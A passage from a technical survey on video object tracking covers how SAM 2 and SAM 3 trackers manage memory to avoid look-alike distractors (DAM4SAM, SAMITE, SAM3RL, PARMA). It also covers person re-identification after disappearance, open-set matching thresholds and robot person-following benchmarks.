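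SENTRY takes the target's recent path from the masks it has chosen itself. If it accepts a distractor and the tracker follows that distractor for ten frames, the whole reference path belongs to the distractor, and from then on the real target fails the test.

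## How trackers with a memory of past frames handle look-alikes

SENTRY and SAMURAI both build on SAM 2, whose stored frames show nearby look-alikes as well as the target. These frames give SAM 2 examples of what not to follow, as long as the masks are correct and the right frames are in memory.

### SAM 2's tracking loop

Videnović and colleagues and Čížek and colleagues describe how SAM 2 handles each frame after the first:

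1. An image encoder turns the frame into a grid of features.
2. Cross-attention compares each cell of this grid with the cells of seven stored frames and adds information from the ones that match best. The seven are the first frame, with the user's mask, and the six most recent frames, with SAM 2's own masks.
3. A decoder produces three candidate masks. It predicts the IoU of each with the true mask and also estimates whether the target is visible.
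4. SAM 2 reports the candidate with the highest predicted IoU, or an empty mask if the target seems to be absent.
5. A memory encoder combines the reported mask with the frame's features and stores the result. The oldest of the six recent frames drops out.

SAM 2 produces three candidate outlines because a prompt can be ambiguous. For example, a click on a bicycle's tyre could mean the tyre or the whole bicycle (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). The predicted IoU helps to choose between such outlines, but a clean outline of the wrong runner can score as high as one of the right runner.

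### How a stored frame marks a look-alike as background

The two runners from the earlier example show how cross-attention can use a stored distractor. Suppose the memory contains a patch of the target, t = (0.98, 0.20, 0), with the label 1, and a patch of the distractor, d = (0.98, −0.20, 0), with the label 0. For each patch in the new frame, a simplified tracker averages the stored labels, weighting each by e^(20 × similarity), so close matches count much more. The table shows the result for the target, now turned sideways, and for the distractor.

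| Memory contains | Target, turned | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| t and some grass | 100% | 100% |
| t and d | 69% | 17% |
| t and six frames that label the turned target as background | 0.3% | 79% |

With only grass for comparison, both runners look like the target. Adding the distractor to the memory separates them because the result then depends on how much better a patch matches t than d. This works even though the distractor is still more similar to t than the turned target is. The same contrast separated the runners before, but here the tracker gets it by storing a frame with both runners in it, without DiMP's optimisation.

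SAM 2 passes on learned features instead of simple labels, and its training determines how it uses them. But the example still explains why the choice of frames in memory matters so much.

### Why the latest frames make a poor memory

At 30 frames per second, SAM 2's six recent frames cover a fifth of a second. They are nearly identical, so storing six adds little over storing one. If the second runner came close to the target a second ago and then moved out of view, he is no longer in the recent frames, and SAM 2 has lost its best example of what to reject.

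Attention divides a fixed total weight among everything in memory, and Videnović and colleagues argue that many near-duplicate frames leave less of it for the useful ones.

SAM 2 has a worse problem when its target is hidden, because it updates its memory in every frame, even when the mask it reports is empty. Once the target has been hidden for a fifth of a second, none of the six recent frames in memory shows it, and only the first frame still does. In one of Videnović and colleagues' examples, SAM 2.1 followed a bus until something hid it completely and then failed to find it again.

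If the target comes back and SAM 2 misses it, the next stored frame contains the target but labels everything as background. After six such frames, as the last row of the table shows, the memory strongly favors labeling the target's current appearance as background, and the tracker readily follows a look-alike that resembles the target in the first frame.

### DAM4SAM

DAM4SAM, the tracker of Videnović and colleagues, keeps SAM 2.1's network unchanged and replaces only the rules for what to store. It divides the six slots beside the first frame into two groups of three:

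- Recent-appearance memory (RAM) is for drawing an accurate outline of the target as it looks now. DAM4SAM updates it every five frames, always includes the latest frame, and never stores a frame with an empty mask.
- Distractor-resolving memory (DRM) is for telling the target from look-alikes. It contains older frames in which a distractor was present and the tracker was apparently still on the target.

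DAM4SAM's recent appearance memory (RAM) uses all six slots until its distractor-resolving memory (DRM) has frames to store. SAM 2 normally marks each recent frame with its age, but DAM4SAM omits this mark from DRM frames because an old view of a distractor can be as useful as a new one.

To fill DRM, DAM4SAM needs to detect distractors. Videnović and colleagues noticed that shortly before SAM 2 switches to a look-alike, one of the two masks it did not choose often already covers that look-alike. DAM4SAM therefore compares the chosen mask with each alternative:

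1. It draws a box around the chosen mask.
2. It takes the largest connected piece of the alternative mask and draws a second box around that piece and the chosen mask together.
3. It divides the area of the first box by the area of the second. A ratio below 0.7 counts as a sign of a distractor.

Suppose the target's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the alternative mask covers a second runner of the same size to the right, with a 20-pixel gap between the two boxes. The joint box is 100 by 100 pixels, so the ratio is 4,000/10,000 = 0.4 and the frame is a candidate for DRM. If the alternative mask only adds the tip of a shoe and widens the box to 44 pixels, the ratio is 0.91 and the frame is not a candidate. The test misses the second runner if he is almost entirely behind the first, because at equal height he has to extend more than 17 pixels beyond the target's box.

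DAM4SAM stores the frame only if tracking also seems stable. The predicted IoU must exceed 0.8, the mask's area must be within 20% of its median over the last ten frames, and at least five frames must have passed since the last DRM update.

### Why both rules are necessary

Videnović and colleagues tested the changes on DiDi, their collection of videos with many distractors:

| Version | Q | Accuracy | Robustness |
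|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 0.649 | 0.720 | 0.887 |
| No updates with empty masks | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.903 |
| Also updates only every fifth frame | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.914 |
| Also DRM, with the stability rule alone | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.932 |
| Also DRM, with the distractor rule alone | 0.644 | 0.691 | 0.913 |
| Also DRM, with both rules (DAM4SAM) | 0.694 | 0.727 | 0.944 |

The distractor rule alone made tracking worse than in the original SAM 2.1. Videnović and colleagues explain that a bad mask can also trigger the rule. If the chosen mask covers only a runner's legs and an alternative covers his whole body, the ratio is low even though there is no second runner. DAM4SAM would then store the legs as the target and the upper body as background, and the mistake would carry over into later masks. Accuracy fell from 0.718 to 0.691 while robustness hardly changed, which fits this explanation.

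The stability rule alone stores reliable frames but doesn't select the ones with distractors. It raised robustness, slightly lowered accuracy, and raised Q by only 0.005. The two rules together raised Q by 0.027, because they select frames that are both reliable and useful for rejecting a look-alike.

Two further tests support the design. Marking the DRM frames with their age lowered Q to 0.669, which removed nearly all of DRM's benefit. Leaving the latest frame out of RAM lowered Q only to 0.685.

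Which frames a tracker stores can matter as much as the size of its network. On DiDi, the smallest version of SAM 2.1 (39 million parameters) reached a robustness of 0.907 with DAM4SAM's memory, while the largest (224 million) reached 0.887 with its original memory. Storing more frames didn't help. On the VOT2022 videos, three slots in each part of DAM4SAM's memory gave an average overlap of 0.792, while the two larger memories that Videnović and colleagues tried gave 0.749 and 0.759.

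### Where DAM4SAM fails

DAM4SAM's distractor test doesn't identify which of two masks is the target. If the tracker has already switched to the second runner and an alternative mask covers the first, the ratio is again 0.4. The stability conditions are also met, because the second runner has a clean outline and, after a few frames, the median area comes from his masks. DAM4SAM's long-term memory then stores a frame that labels the real target as background.

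In *PARMA*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) list wrongly stored DRM frames as a failure of DAM4SAM and say that the tracker never discards them. Under its published design, DAM4SAM should drop a wrong frame after storing three newer ones, but that could take a long time if few later frames pass the test for storage.

DAM4SAM's test also depends on SAM 2 proposing the distractor. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *SAMITE* that SAM 2's three masks usually cover the same object. In their example, all three are on the wrong basketball, so DAM4SAM detects no distractor. They wrongly describe DAM4SAM as excluding frames with a detected distractor. It actually looks for such frames, but their criticism still holds.

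Videnović and colleagues report two kinds of failure in their tracker, DAM4SAM. The first occurs when the target looks extremely similar to something else in the scene. In one video, DAM4SAM followed a white rabbit in front of an avalanche for almost half the video, then lost it against the snow. The second involves internal distractors, where the tracker is following one part of an object and its mask grows to cover more of that object.

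Better memory probably wouldn't fix the growing masks. Videnović and colleagues had SAM 2 redo a frame where this had happened, with only the first frame and its correct mask in memory. The mask was still too large, which suggests that the error comes from how SAM 2 segments objects and not from bad frames in memory. But DAM4SAM's memory can help in milder cases. It kept the tracker on a flamingo's head where SAM 2.1 jumped to the beak or spread to the whole body.

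### SAM2Long and SAMITE

SAM2Long postpones the choice between masks. It keeps several versions of the tracking history, each with its own memory, and extends each one with SAM 2's three candidate masks. Alansari, Naseer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking*, give the score of a history as

new score = old score + log(predicted IoU + ε),

where ε is a small constant. SAM2Long keeps the histories with the highest scores and picks the winner at the end of the video, so it can't guide a live camera.

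Comparing whole histories can keep the tracker from choosing a mask that looks slightly better now but leads to poor masks later. It helps less against a look-alike, because following the wrong object can produce good masks indefinitely. Suppose the target has turned, and the predicted IoU in every frame is 0.90 for a history that follows it and 0.95 for one that follows the distractor. After 20 frames, the wrong history's summed log score is ahead by 20 × log(0.95/0.90) = 1.08, and its lead keeps growing. This may be why SAM2Long did no better than SAM 2.1 on DiDi.

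SAMITE instead changes how the tracker selects past frames. It averages the features inside each mask into a single vector, then compares the vectors from the last 30 frames with those from the first and previous frames. Similarity to the first frame has a weight of 0.7 and similarity to the previous frame 0.3. The tracker keeps the five highest-scoring frames in memory, along with the first and previous frames.

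SAMITE, by Xu and colleagues, also gives SAM 2 a rough map of where the target should be. The map is brightest in areas that resemble the target and are close to its last position. SAMITE uses the resulting mask only if it passes a consistency check, which works backward from the new mask to the stored frames and tests whether it recovers their masks.

Selecting frames by similarity has the same weakness as in the earlier example of the two runners. If the tracker has just switched to the distractor, a frame of that runner facing the camera scores 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.94. An older frame of the turned target scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.79, so SAMITE would choose the wrong frame. SAMITE still did well in tests by Alansari and colleagues. With SAM 2's largest network, its Q on DiDi was 0.684, compared with 0.694 for DAM4SAM and 0.647 for plain SAM 2. With the next smaller network,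 its Q was 0.694, compared with 0.664 for DAM4SAM.

### How SAM 3 keeps identities apart

SAM 3 can start from a written phrase such as "player in red" and track everything that matches it. To do this, Carion and colleagues combined a detector with a tracker much like SAM 2's. The detector searches each frame for all players in red without distinguishing between them. The tracker carries each player's mask forward from the previous frame and must tell the players apart.

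The system then matches the tracker's masks to the detections by IoU. A detection that matches no existing mask starts a new track. Several further rules remove bad tracks or repair them:

- Each track gains a point in every frame where it matches a detection and loses one where it doesn't. SAM 3 waits 15 frames before showing its results and deletes new tracks whose total is negative by then. It hides older tracks while their total is below zero.
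- Every 16 frames, if a track and a detection overlap with an IoU of at least 0.8 and both have high confidence, SAM 3 restarts the track from the detector's mask.
- If the best-matching detection fits the track's box poorly, with an IoU below 0.85, SAM 3 also restarts the track from the detection.

Carion and colleagues present the regular restarts as a way to recover when obstacles or similar objects cause the tracker to lose its target. The rules should work well when a mask has spread onto the grass or shrunk to a leg, but they are unlikely to correct an identity switch. After a track moves from one player in red to another, the detector still finds a match because the second player also fits the phrase. That detection overlaps heavily with the track's mask, so the track gains a point in every frame. The regular restart then puts a clean mask of the wrong player into memory. A restart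 might even cause a switch while two players cross, if the best-matching detection is of the player in front.

SAM 3 also follows each object separately. Carion and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the tracks share no information that could resolve an ambiguity. After two players cross, both tracks could end up on the same player. SAM 3 deletes duplicate tracks only if they began within the last 15 frames, so it would keep both if they had been running longer. The other player would then match neither track and receive a new identity.

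Carion and colleagues compared the full system with a simpler version that uses the same detector but links its detections from frame to frame without a memory-based tracker. They used a score called pHOTA, which measures both how well a system finds objects and how consistently it identifies them. On three sets of videos, the full system scored 58.0, 69.9 and 63.6, the simpler version scored 55.7, 68.2 and 60.0, and people scored 70.5, 78.4 and 72.3. These results don't show how much of the gap between the full system and people comes from identity switches, because missed objects also lower the score.

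### Do the older memory rules still help?

When a user marks one target in the first frame, as in the VOT contests, SAM 3 relies on its tracker. This is still close to SAM 2's, but it has a stronger image encoder and a stricter memory, which keeps only frames where the target seems to be clearly present, plus the latest one. Čížek and colleagues added the memory rules designed for SAM 2 to SAM 3 and compared them with SAM3RL, their own learned version:

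| Memory | DiDi, Q | VOTS2026, Q | LaSOT extension, AUC (%) | MOSEv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3's own | 0.714 | 0.664 | 61.7 | 59.8 |
| SAMURAI | 0.718 | 0.640 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| SAM2Long | 0.717 | 0.679 | 62.0 | 59.3 |
| DAM4SAM | 0.718 | 0.667 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| SAMITE | 0.718 | 0.654 | 64.7 | 53.4 |
| SAM3RL | 0.720 | 0.700 | 64.7 | 60.9 |

DAM4SAM's gain on DiDi shrank from 0.045 with SAM 2.1 to 0.004 with SAM 3. Alansari and colleagues' own version had a somewhat larger gain, from 0.709 to 0.721, with robustness rising from 0.945 to 0.960. The gain must have shrunk partly because SAM 3 already leaves most frames without a visible target out of memory, a change that gave SAM 2.1 about a third of DAM4SAM's improvement. SAM 3's better features probably also separate more look-alikes from the target on their own.

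Hand-written rules can still help, since DAM4SAM added 3.3 points on LaSOT's extension. But all four rules lowered SAM 3's score on MOSEv2, so the same rule can help or hurt depending on the kind of video.

Alansari and colleagues note that most of these trackers differ mainly in how they choose recent frames, so DRM could be combined with any of them. They combined SAMURAI's selection of recent frames with DRM in SAM 2. On LaSOT, this raised the AUC of a mid-sized DAM4SAM from 73.2% to 74.5% but lowered that of the largest version from 75.1% to 74.9%.

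### Learning what to remember

SAM3RL replaces the hand-written rules with a small network trained by trial and error. At each update, the network receives a description of the seven stored frames and the new one, including their ages, confidence scores, positions and similarities to each other. It then discards one of the eight, which can be the new frame but never the first. SAM 2's rule would always discard the oldest of the recent frames.

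During training, Čížek and colleagues rewarded the network for tracking the target better than SAM 3 did with its usual memory on the same frame. Subtracting SAM 3's score keeps decisions from earning a high reward just because the video is easy.

Unlike the hand-written rules, the learned policy stores nearly all medium-confidence frames but rejects the highest-confidence ones about as often as those in which the target seems to be absent. The highest-confidence frames probably look much like those already in memory and so add little. The policy also keeps older frames than SAM 3 does and stores more new ones when the target moves or changes. In one video, it stored few frames while a rabbit sat still and many when the rabbit hopped away.

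Some of SAM3RL's improvement comes from updating its memory less often, only every sixth frame in videos with 30 frames per second. When Čížek and colleagues gave SAM 3's own selection rule the same schedule, its Q on VOTS2026 rose from 0.664 to 0.681, almost half of SAM3RL's gain. On DiDi, the schedule alone slightly lowered Q, and SAM3RL's total gain was only 0.006. Learned memory has improved tracking overall, but the evidence that it helps with look-alikes is weak.

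### Running several memories at once

Wang and colleagues' PARMA runs several memory rules side by side on SAM 2.1. One branch is DAM4SAM, another uses SAMURAI's motion rule, and a third is like DAM4SAM but never stores distractor frames, in case DAM4SAM has stored a wrong one. Two more branches vary the choice of past frames, and a sixth compares the current frame only with the first. Because the branches share image features, PARMA takes only about twice as long per frame as DAM4SAM alone.

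PARMA groups the boxes from the first five branches by overlap. If they all agree, it reports DAM4SAM's box. If not, a small trained model scores each group from 95 measurements, such as the smoothness of its path and its resemblance to early views of the target. PARMA replaces DAM4SAM's box only if another group scores clearly higher. It never changes any branch's memory, so a wrong choice doesn't affect tracking in later frames, but PARMA also can't help a branch that has lost the target recover.

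On LaSOT, PARMA had an AUC of 77.2%, against 74.8% for DAM4SAM. On TNL2K, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues had not used to design PARMA, it improved on its own DAM4SAM branch by 1.9 points. Always choosing the best group would have added 3.3 points. On LaSOT and three other benchmarks, 79% of the gain came from frames where PARMA reported the SAMURAI branch's output, which suggests that motion provides information that DAM4SAM's memory lacks.

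In one video of several robots, DAM4SAM and the four other trackers that Wang and colleagues tested were all following the wrong robot from about frame 2,700. PARMA was back on the right one by frame 2,800. But agreement between branches is weak evidence that they are right when they all use the same features. In a video of two identical dancing shoes, three branches switched to the wrong shoe together while DAM4SAM stayed on the right one. PARMA followed the three branches, and its AUC for that video was 22 points lower than DAM4SAM's.

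### SAM 3.1 and other additions in 2026

Meta released SAM 3.1 on 27 March 2026, according to its *SAM 3* code repository. The main change, Object Multiplex, is a shared memory for following many objects together, which addresses the limitation that Carion and colleagues named. In principle, a model that processes both players in red together can identify one and rule that player out when looking for the other, much as KeepTrack did by matching all candidates at once.

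Most of the published results concern speed. Meta's *SAM 3.1* model card reports that the model is about seven times faster than its predecessor with 128 objects and does better on six of seven video segmentation benchmarks. Meta also says in its announcement that processing objects together improves accuracy in crowded scenes. *SAM 3.1 vs SAM 3 Faster Video Tracking*, by the data-labelling company Labellerr, gives the gain on MOSEv2 as 2.0 points and describes the results for phrase-based tracking as mixed. None of these figures counts identity switches, so it is unclear how much the shared memory helps to keep similar objects apart. It may also help little when a user marks only one runner, because the others are then not tracked.

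Another approach is to leave SAM 3's memory unchanged and give it extra prompts from separate trackers and a language model that can interpret images. The MOSE-winning system of Zhang and colleagues does this, and it scored 56.9% without retraining. Zhang and colleagues say that SAM 3 does poorly on tiny objects and those identified mainly by their meaning because it has a poor understanding of what the target is, which no choice of stored frames would fully correct.

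## Recognising the target again after it has disappeared

Most of the methods described so far rely on the target probably being near its last position and looking much as it did a moment ago. After an absence, they can't rely on either. At 25 frames per second, a one-pixel measurement error grows to about 212 pixels after six seconds without a measurement, according to the formula of Cao and colleagues. That is more than five times the width of the runners in the earlier example. The target may also come back facing the other way or in different light.

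After a target disappears, a tracker has to recognise it mainly by appearance. Physical limits also rule out some candidates, since a runner can't be in two places at once or cross a stadium in two seconds, but they exclude few after a long gap. The target may still be out of view, in which case even the best match is wrong. A tracker that readily reports absence makes this mistake less often, but it can miss the target's return.

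### Training an embedding to tell individuals apart

Re-identification means deciding whether an object now in view is the same individual seen earlier. Most research on it concerns people in surveillance footage. A system compares each new image, called the query, with a stored gallery of images of known people. In a tracker, the gallery contains views of the target, and the image of each person in the new frame is a query.

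The comparison works much like Siamese matching, but the training is different. The network learns from photographs labelled by person, usually with two losses. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, use both:

- The classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right person. It is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. The people in real use are strangers to the network, so designers discard the layer that names people and keep the embedding beneath it.
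- The triplet loss compares three photographs: an anchor a, a positive p of the same person and a negative n of someone else. With D for the distance between two embeddings, it is max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m). The loss is zero only if the other person is farther from the anchor than the same person is, by at least the margin m. Xiao and colleagues set m to 0.3.

In the two-runner example, the target's first view is 0.62 away from his sideways view but only 0.40 away from the distractor. The triplet loss is therefore 0.62 − 0.40 + 0.3 = 0.52, and training would change the network to reduce it. Every triplet contains a second individual, whereas many of SiamFC's training pairs contained only background besides the target.

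A model learns little from a triplet if the two people look nothing alike. So in *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) fill their training batches with people who resemble each other and photographs of the same person in very different outfits. They use a related loss and measure Rank-1, the share of queries whose nearest match is the right person. On PRCC, a dataset of people photographed in two outfits each, random batches gave a Rank-1 of 67.1%. Choosing look-alikes as negatives raised it to 72.0%, and also choosing photographs of the same person in different outfits raised it to 73.6%. On a set of celebrity photographs, choosing look-alikes raised Rank-1 by only one point.

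### When the right answer is "none of these"

Rank-1 is a closed-set measure, which means the right person is always in the gallery. A tracker has to make an open-set decision, accepting the nearest match only if it is close enough and otherwise reporting that the target is absent.

A model that is good at ranking the right person first may still be poor at recognising when that person isn't in the gallery. In *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on LTCC, another set of photographs in which people change clothes. Their best single model ranked the right person first in 76.7% of searches (its Rank-1 score). When they set its threshold so that only 1% of searches for people missing from the gallery produced a match, the model failed to identify 42% of the people who were in the gallery.

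Combining four models by taking their highest score gave a Rank-1 of 76.1% and a miss rate of 33%. Putting the scores on a common scale before combining them raised Rank-1 to 79.1% but also raised the miss rate to 48%. The miss rates varied by more than ten points between random splits of the gallery, so the comparison is rough, but the higher Rank-1 clearly didn't bring a matching improvement in rejection.

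The number of strangers matters too. If each has a probability p of passing the threshold, the probability that at least one of n strangers passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Strangers | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

A threshold that seems strict thus produces a false match in about two out of five crowds of 50. To keep the risk at 1% for the whole crowd, p would have to be about 0.02%. A false match is most likely while the target is away, because a target who is present will often outscore the strangers. The formula also assumes that strangers are independent and equally likely to pass, but a teammate in the same kit is far more likely to pass than a random passer-by.

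A stricter threshold also rejects more true matches. At a false-accept rate of 1% per pair of images, Yao and colleagues' best single model accepted only 32% of the true pairs on LTCC. A gallery with several views of the target gives the target more than one chance to be matched, but a 1% false-accept rate is already demanding when clothes change.

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that the best threshold changes with the matching model and the conditions, so operators have to find it again for each deployment. In police face searches, accepting a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out.

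Some people also attract more false matches than others. Somebody in a plain black coat, for example, may resemble many people in a crowd. Yao and colleagues correct for this by comparing each person in the gallery with everyone else in it and taking the highest tenth of those scores. They then convert each new score F to (F − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that top tenth, adjusted towards the average for the gallery. Each match is therefore judged against the false matches that person usually attracts. The correction reduced misses from 37% to 31% on LTCC and from 19% to 11% on a set of videos.

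*HotSpotter to HardSpotter* sets a separate threshold for each query. Most animals in a large gallery are not the one in the query, so their scores show how high an accidental match can be. A tracker could do the same with the scores of strangers it has already seen near its target. The network can also be trained for cases where the person is absent. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a loss that includes queries with no match in the gallery and penalises high scores for them.

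### Clothes, cameras and background

Much of what these embeddings encode about a person is clothing. Xiao and colleagues tested one model, CLIP-ReID, and found that its Rank-1 accuracy fell from 100% to 61.5% on PRCC and from 84.7% to 36.2% on LTCC when people changed clothes. In PRCC, the images of changed outfits come from a different camera than those of unchanged ones, so clothing may not explain the whole drop there.

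Specialised training helps, but models still recognise people less accurately after they change clothes. On PRCC, Nir and colleagues' best result is 74.5% for changed clothes, compared with 100% when clothes stay the same. On LTCC, their best result is 60.9% for changed clothes, compared with 93.8% when the gallery includes photographs in both the same and different outfits. Models that learn to ignore clothes can also come to rely on hairstyle, and *MSP-ReID* (2026) describes a method to prevent this.

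A tracker that loses its target for ten seconds can sensibly use clothes to recognise it, since few people change in that time. Ignoring clothes can also reduce accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' model takes a written prompt that states whether clothes have changed. Wrongly describing them as changed lowered Rank-1 on LTCC from 88.2% to 86.1%, and wrongly describing them as unchanged lowered it from 52.0% to 48.5%. A tracker that relies on clothes will tend to reject a target who has taken off a jacket and accept a stranger in the same uniform. Tests with changed clothes mainly measure how often the tracker fails to recognise the target.

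The camera also affects the embedding. Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, found that photographs from one camera tend to have similar embeddings even if they show different people, especially when the footage differs from the training data. They corrected each embedding f from camera c with

f̂ = (f − m_c)/σ_c,

where m_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of all embeddings from that camera. This removes what the camera's images have in common. On photographs from Market-1501, a standard collection, it raised Rank-1 from 76.0% to 84.1% without any retraining. Grouping the photographs by body angle instead (front, back or side) gave 81.1%, and grouping them by both gave 87.2%.

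Correcting for brightness and sharpness also helped, so a robot with a single camera can have the same problem when its target walks from a dim corridor into sunlight. The effect of background is harder to assess because photographs from one fixed camera usually share the same background, lighting and angle, and these tests don't separate the three. Background may still matter, since many of the errors with Kargın's bronze dwarfs involved photographs filled mostly by background.

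### When everyone looks alike

Appearance is much less useful for telling people apart when they are dancers in matching costumes. *DanceTrack* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) contains 100 videos, mostly of group dances, with an average of nine people each. A re-identification network gave the dancers in a frame more similar embeddings than it gave the pedestrians in MOT17. The dancers also swap places far more often than the pedestrians do.

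These videos are for multi-object tracking, in which a program follows everyone at once and gives each person a number. Such trackers usually detect all the people in a new frame and then match them to the existing tracks. A typical cost for matching track i to detection j is

cᵢⱼ = w × (1 − appearance similarity) + (1 − w) × (1 − IoU with the predicted box).

The tracker chooses the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost. Suppose w is 0.5 and two dancers wear the same costume. For one track, the right dancer has an appearance cost of 0.06 and a motion cost of 0.30, while the wrong dancer has an appearance cost of 0.05 and a motion cost of 0.80. The total cost is 0.18 for the right dancer and 0.43 for the wrong one, so the difference in motion outweighs the small error in appearance.

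Now suppose the right dancer has been out of sight for five seconds. The predicted box is so far off that it overlaps neither dancer, so the motion part is 1 for both. The costs become 0.530 for the right dancer and 0.525 for the wrong one, and the tracker picks the wrong dancer because of a meaningless difference in appearance.

Sun and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty remains when detection is perfect. They gave a simple tracker the true boxes and had it match them from frame to frame by IoU alone:

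| Score | MOT17 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| IDF1 | 97.8 | 63.5 |
| Association accuracy | 97.3 | 53.6 |
| HOTA | 98.1 | 72.8 |

The scores disagree because they count identity mistakes differently. An identity switch occurs when a person's track number differs from the last one that person had. MOTA adds up missed people, false detections and identity switches, divides the sum by the number of true boxes and subtracts the result from 1. It counts a switch only once, however long the wrong number stays.

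For example, a video with ten dancers and 1,000 frames has 10,000 true boxes. If two dancers swap track numbers halfway through and never swap back, those two switches lower MOTA by only 0.02 percentage points. IDF1 matches each person to the track number that fits best over the whole video and counts every box with a different number as an error. The swap leaves 1,000 boxes with the wrong number, so IDF1 drops to 90%. HOTA is roughly a geometric mean of detection and association scores, so it also reveals the problem in the table.

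Overlap between frames is almost enough to solve MOT17, but this test shows that it is far from enough when people keep crossing paths. The tracker didn't use appearance, so we can't tell from this result how much a good embedding would help.

### A robot that follows one person

A robot that carries someone's luggage has to solve the same problem from a moving camera at waist height. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Person Re-Identification for Robot Person Following with Online Continual Learning*, built a system that keeps training its embedding while it follows someone. Online continual learning means learning from a stream of new data without losing what the network learned earlier. The system works as follows:

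1. ByteTrack, a multi-object tracker, follows everyone in view. One track belongs to the target, and the others provide examples of people who are not the target.
2. A network computes separate features for ten body parts, such as the front of the torso or the back of the legs, and the system notes which parts are visible.
3. A small classifier for each part learns to separate the target from the others, using the latest 64 samples. The target's confidence score is the average over the visible parts.
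4. A long-term memory stores up to 512 samples. The system adds a view only if the network's loss on it is noticeably higher than before, which suggests that the view contains something new. It retrains part of the network on old and recent samples together, with classification and triplet losses.
5. If the target disappears, training stops and everyone in view becomes a candidate. The system accepts a person only after a confidence above 0.7 in five frames in a row.

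The last rule filters out brief false matches. It is less effective against a look-alike, which is likely to score high in all five frames.

On four of the team's own videos, which include people who look alike, the system tracked the target in 93.5% to 96.8% of frames, compared with 20.2% to 82.4% with a fixed network. The largest gain, from 20.2% to 94.9%, came in a long corridor sequence. Training only on recent samples lowered that sequence's result by 11 points, so most of the gain came from adapting the network and a smaller part from the long-term memory.

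Recognising the target again proved much harder in real crowds. For *TPT-Bench* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), students pushed a cart with cameras behind another student through canteens, markets and metro stations. The 48 recordings last 6.6 minutes on average. In a typical recording, the target disappears 45 times, mostly for less than six seconds, and about ten other people are in view while the target is missing.

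The main measure is the F-score, which combines the share of the tracker's reports that are right with the share of the target's visible time that it covers. A second measure, AMR, is the share of visible frames the tracker still covers when its threshold is high enough to prevent any false reports. AMR matters for a robot that must never follow a stranger.

| Tracker | F-score (%) | AMR (%) |
|---|---|---|
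| DiMP | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| LTMU | 37.0 | 2.3 |
| KeepTrack | 37.2 | 3.6 |
| 2023 system, fixed small network | 46.9 | 3.9 |
| 2023 system, continual learning | 58.6 | 11.3 |
| 2023 system, fixed large network | 66.1 | 16.3 |

The general trackers did poorly, even though KeepTrack explicitly tracks distractors and LTMU has its meta-updater. Continual learning helped again, but replacing the small network with KPR, a larger one designed for partly hidden people, helped more. The team did not combine the two because training KPR requires labelled body joints, which are hard to get while the robot is moving.

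Even the best version covered only 16.3% of the target's visible time without a false report. That figure probably understates how well it identifies the target, because a badly fitting box around the right person also counts as false. On an older, easier set of videos, the same version had an F-score of 99.1% but an AMR of only 55.5%.

The best version still failed in some videos. In one, it had mostly seen the target from behind before losing him. It then failed to recognise him from the front, although he had faced the camera earlier, and found him only when he turned his back again. In another, the light had changed, and a stranger scored 0.57 while the target was away. The target scored about the same on returning, so no threshold could have reliably separated the two.

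CARPE-ID, a rival method, describes the target with a running average. *TPT-Bench* reports an F-score of 55.3% for it with the same large network. According to *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), CARPE-ID has trouble when someone returns to an older appearance, such as by putting a jacket back on. A running average gradually loses the old appearance, as it did for the two runners.

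*TPT-Bench* has no recordings from hospitals or factories, where many people wear the same uniform. *Follow-Bench 2.0* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test from late 2026, does include look-alikes. The robot has to stay close to its target without hitting anyone, and pedestrians who resemble the target appear at the highest of four difficulty levels. The best system, again ByteTrack with re-identification, succeeded in 51.6% of trials overall, 47.2% at the third level and 46.5% at the fourth. The small difference between the last two levels could be chance, and the crowds also change between levels, so we can learn little from the test about the effect of look-alikes in particular.

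The larger network that helped so much on *TPT-Bench* did not improve results here (50.8%). The team suggests that both networks fail in the hardest views, and that in easier views the robot is often already stuck in the crowd by the time it recognises its target. In a cluttered park with narrow paths, every system failed every trial.

### Prompting SAM 3 again with later views

A program that can process a whole video before answering has another option. It can look for clear views of the target in later frames and give them to the tracker as extra examples. Gao, Li and Han (2026), in *Re-Prompting SAM 3 via Object Retrieval*, entered such a system in the MOSE contest at the 2026 PVUW workshop:

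1. SAM 3's detector takes the target's mask from the first frame and finds objects of the same category in all later frames.
2. DINOv3 computes features for each of these candidates, for the original target and for flipped and rotated copies of the target.
3. Each candidate's score is its highest cosine similarity to any version of the target.
4. The system keeps the three best candidates, skipping near-duplicates from neighbouring frames.
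5. SAM 3's tracker starts again with four masks: the user's and these three.

If one of the extra masks marks the target after it has reappeared, the tracker no longer has to recognise it from the first frame alone. In one published example, the tracker lost the target or followed similar objects without the extra masks, but found the right object with them. In another, even with them, the tracker missed the target when it reappeared near the end.

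The system came third with 51.2%, behind Zhang and colleagues' winning system at 56.9%. It had the highest disappearance score of the top five (66.2%), but its reappearance score was only 32.6%, compared with 44.1% for the winner. That is disappointing for a method aimed at reappearance. Gao and colleagues give no score for the same model without the extra masks, so the gain from re-prompting is unknown.

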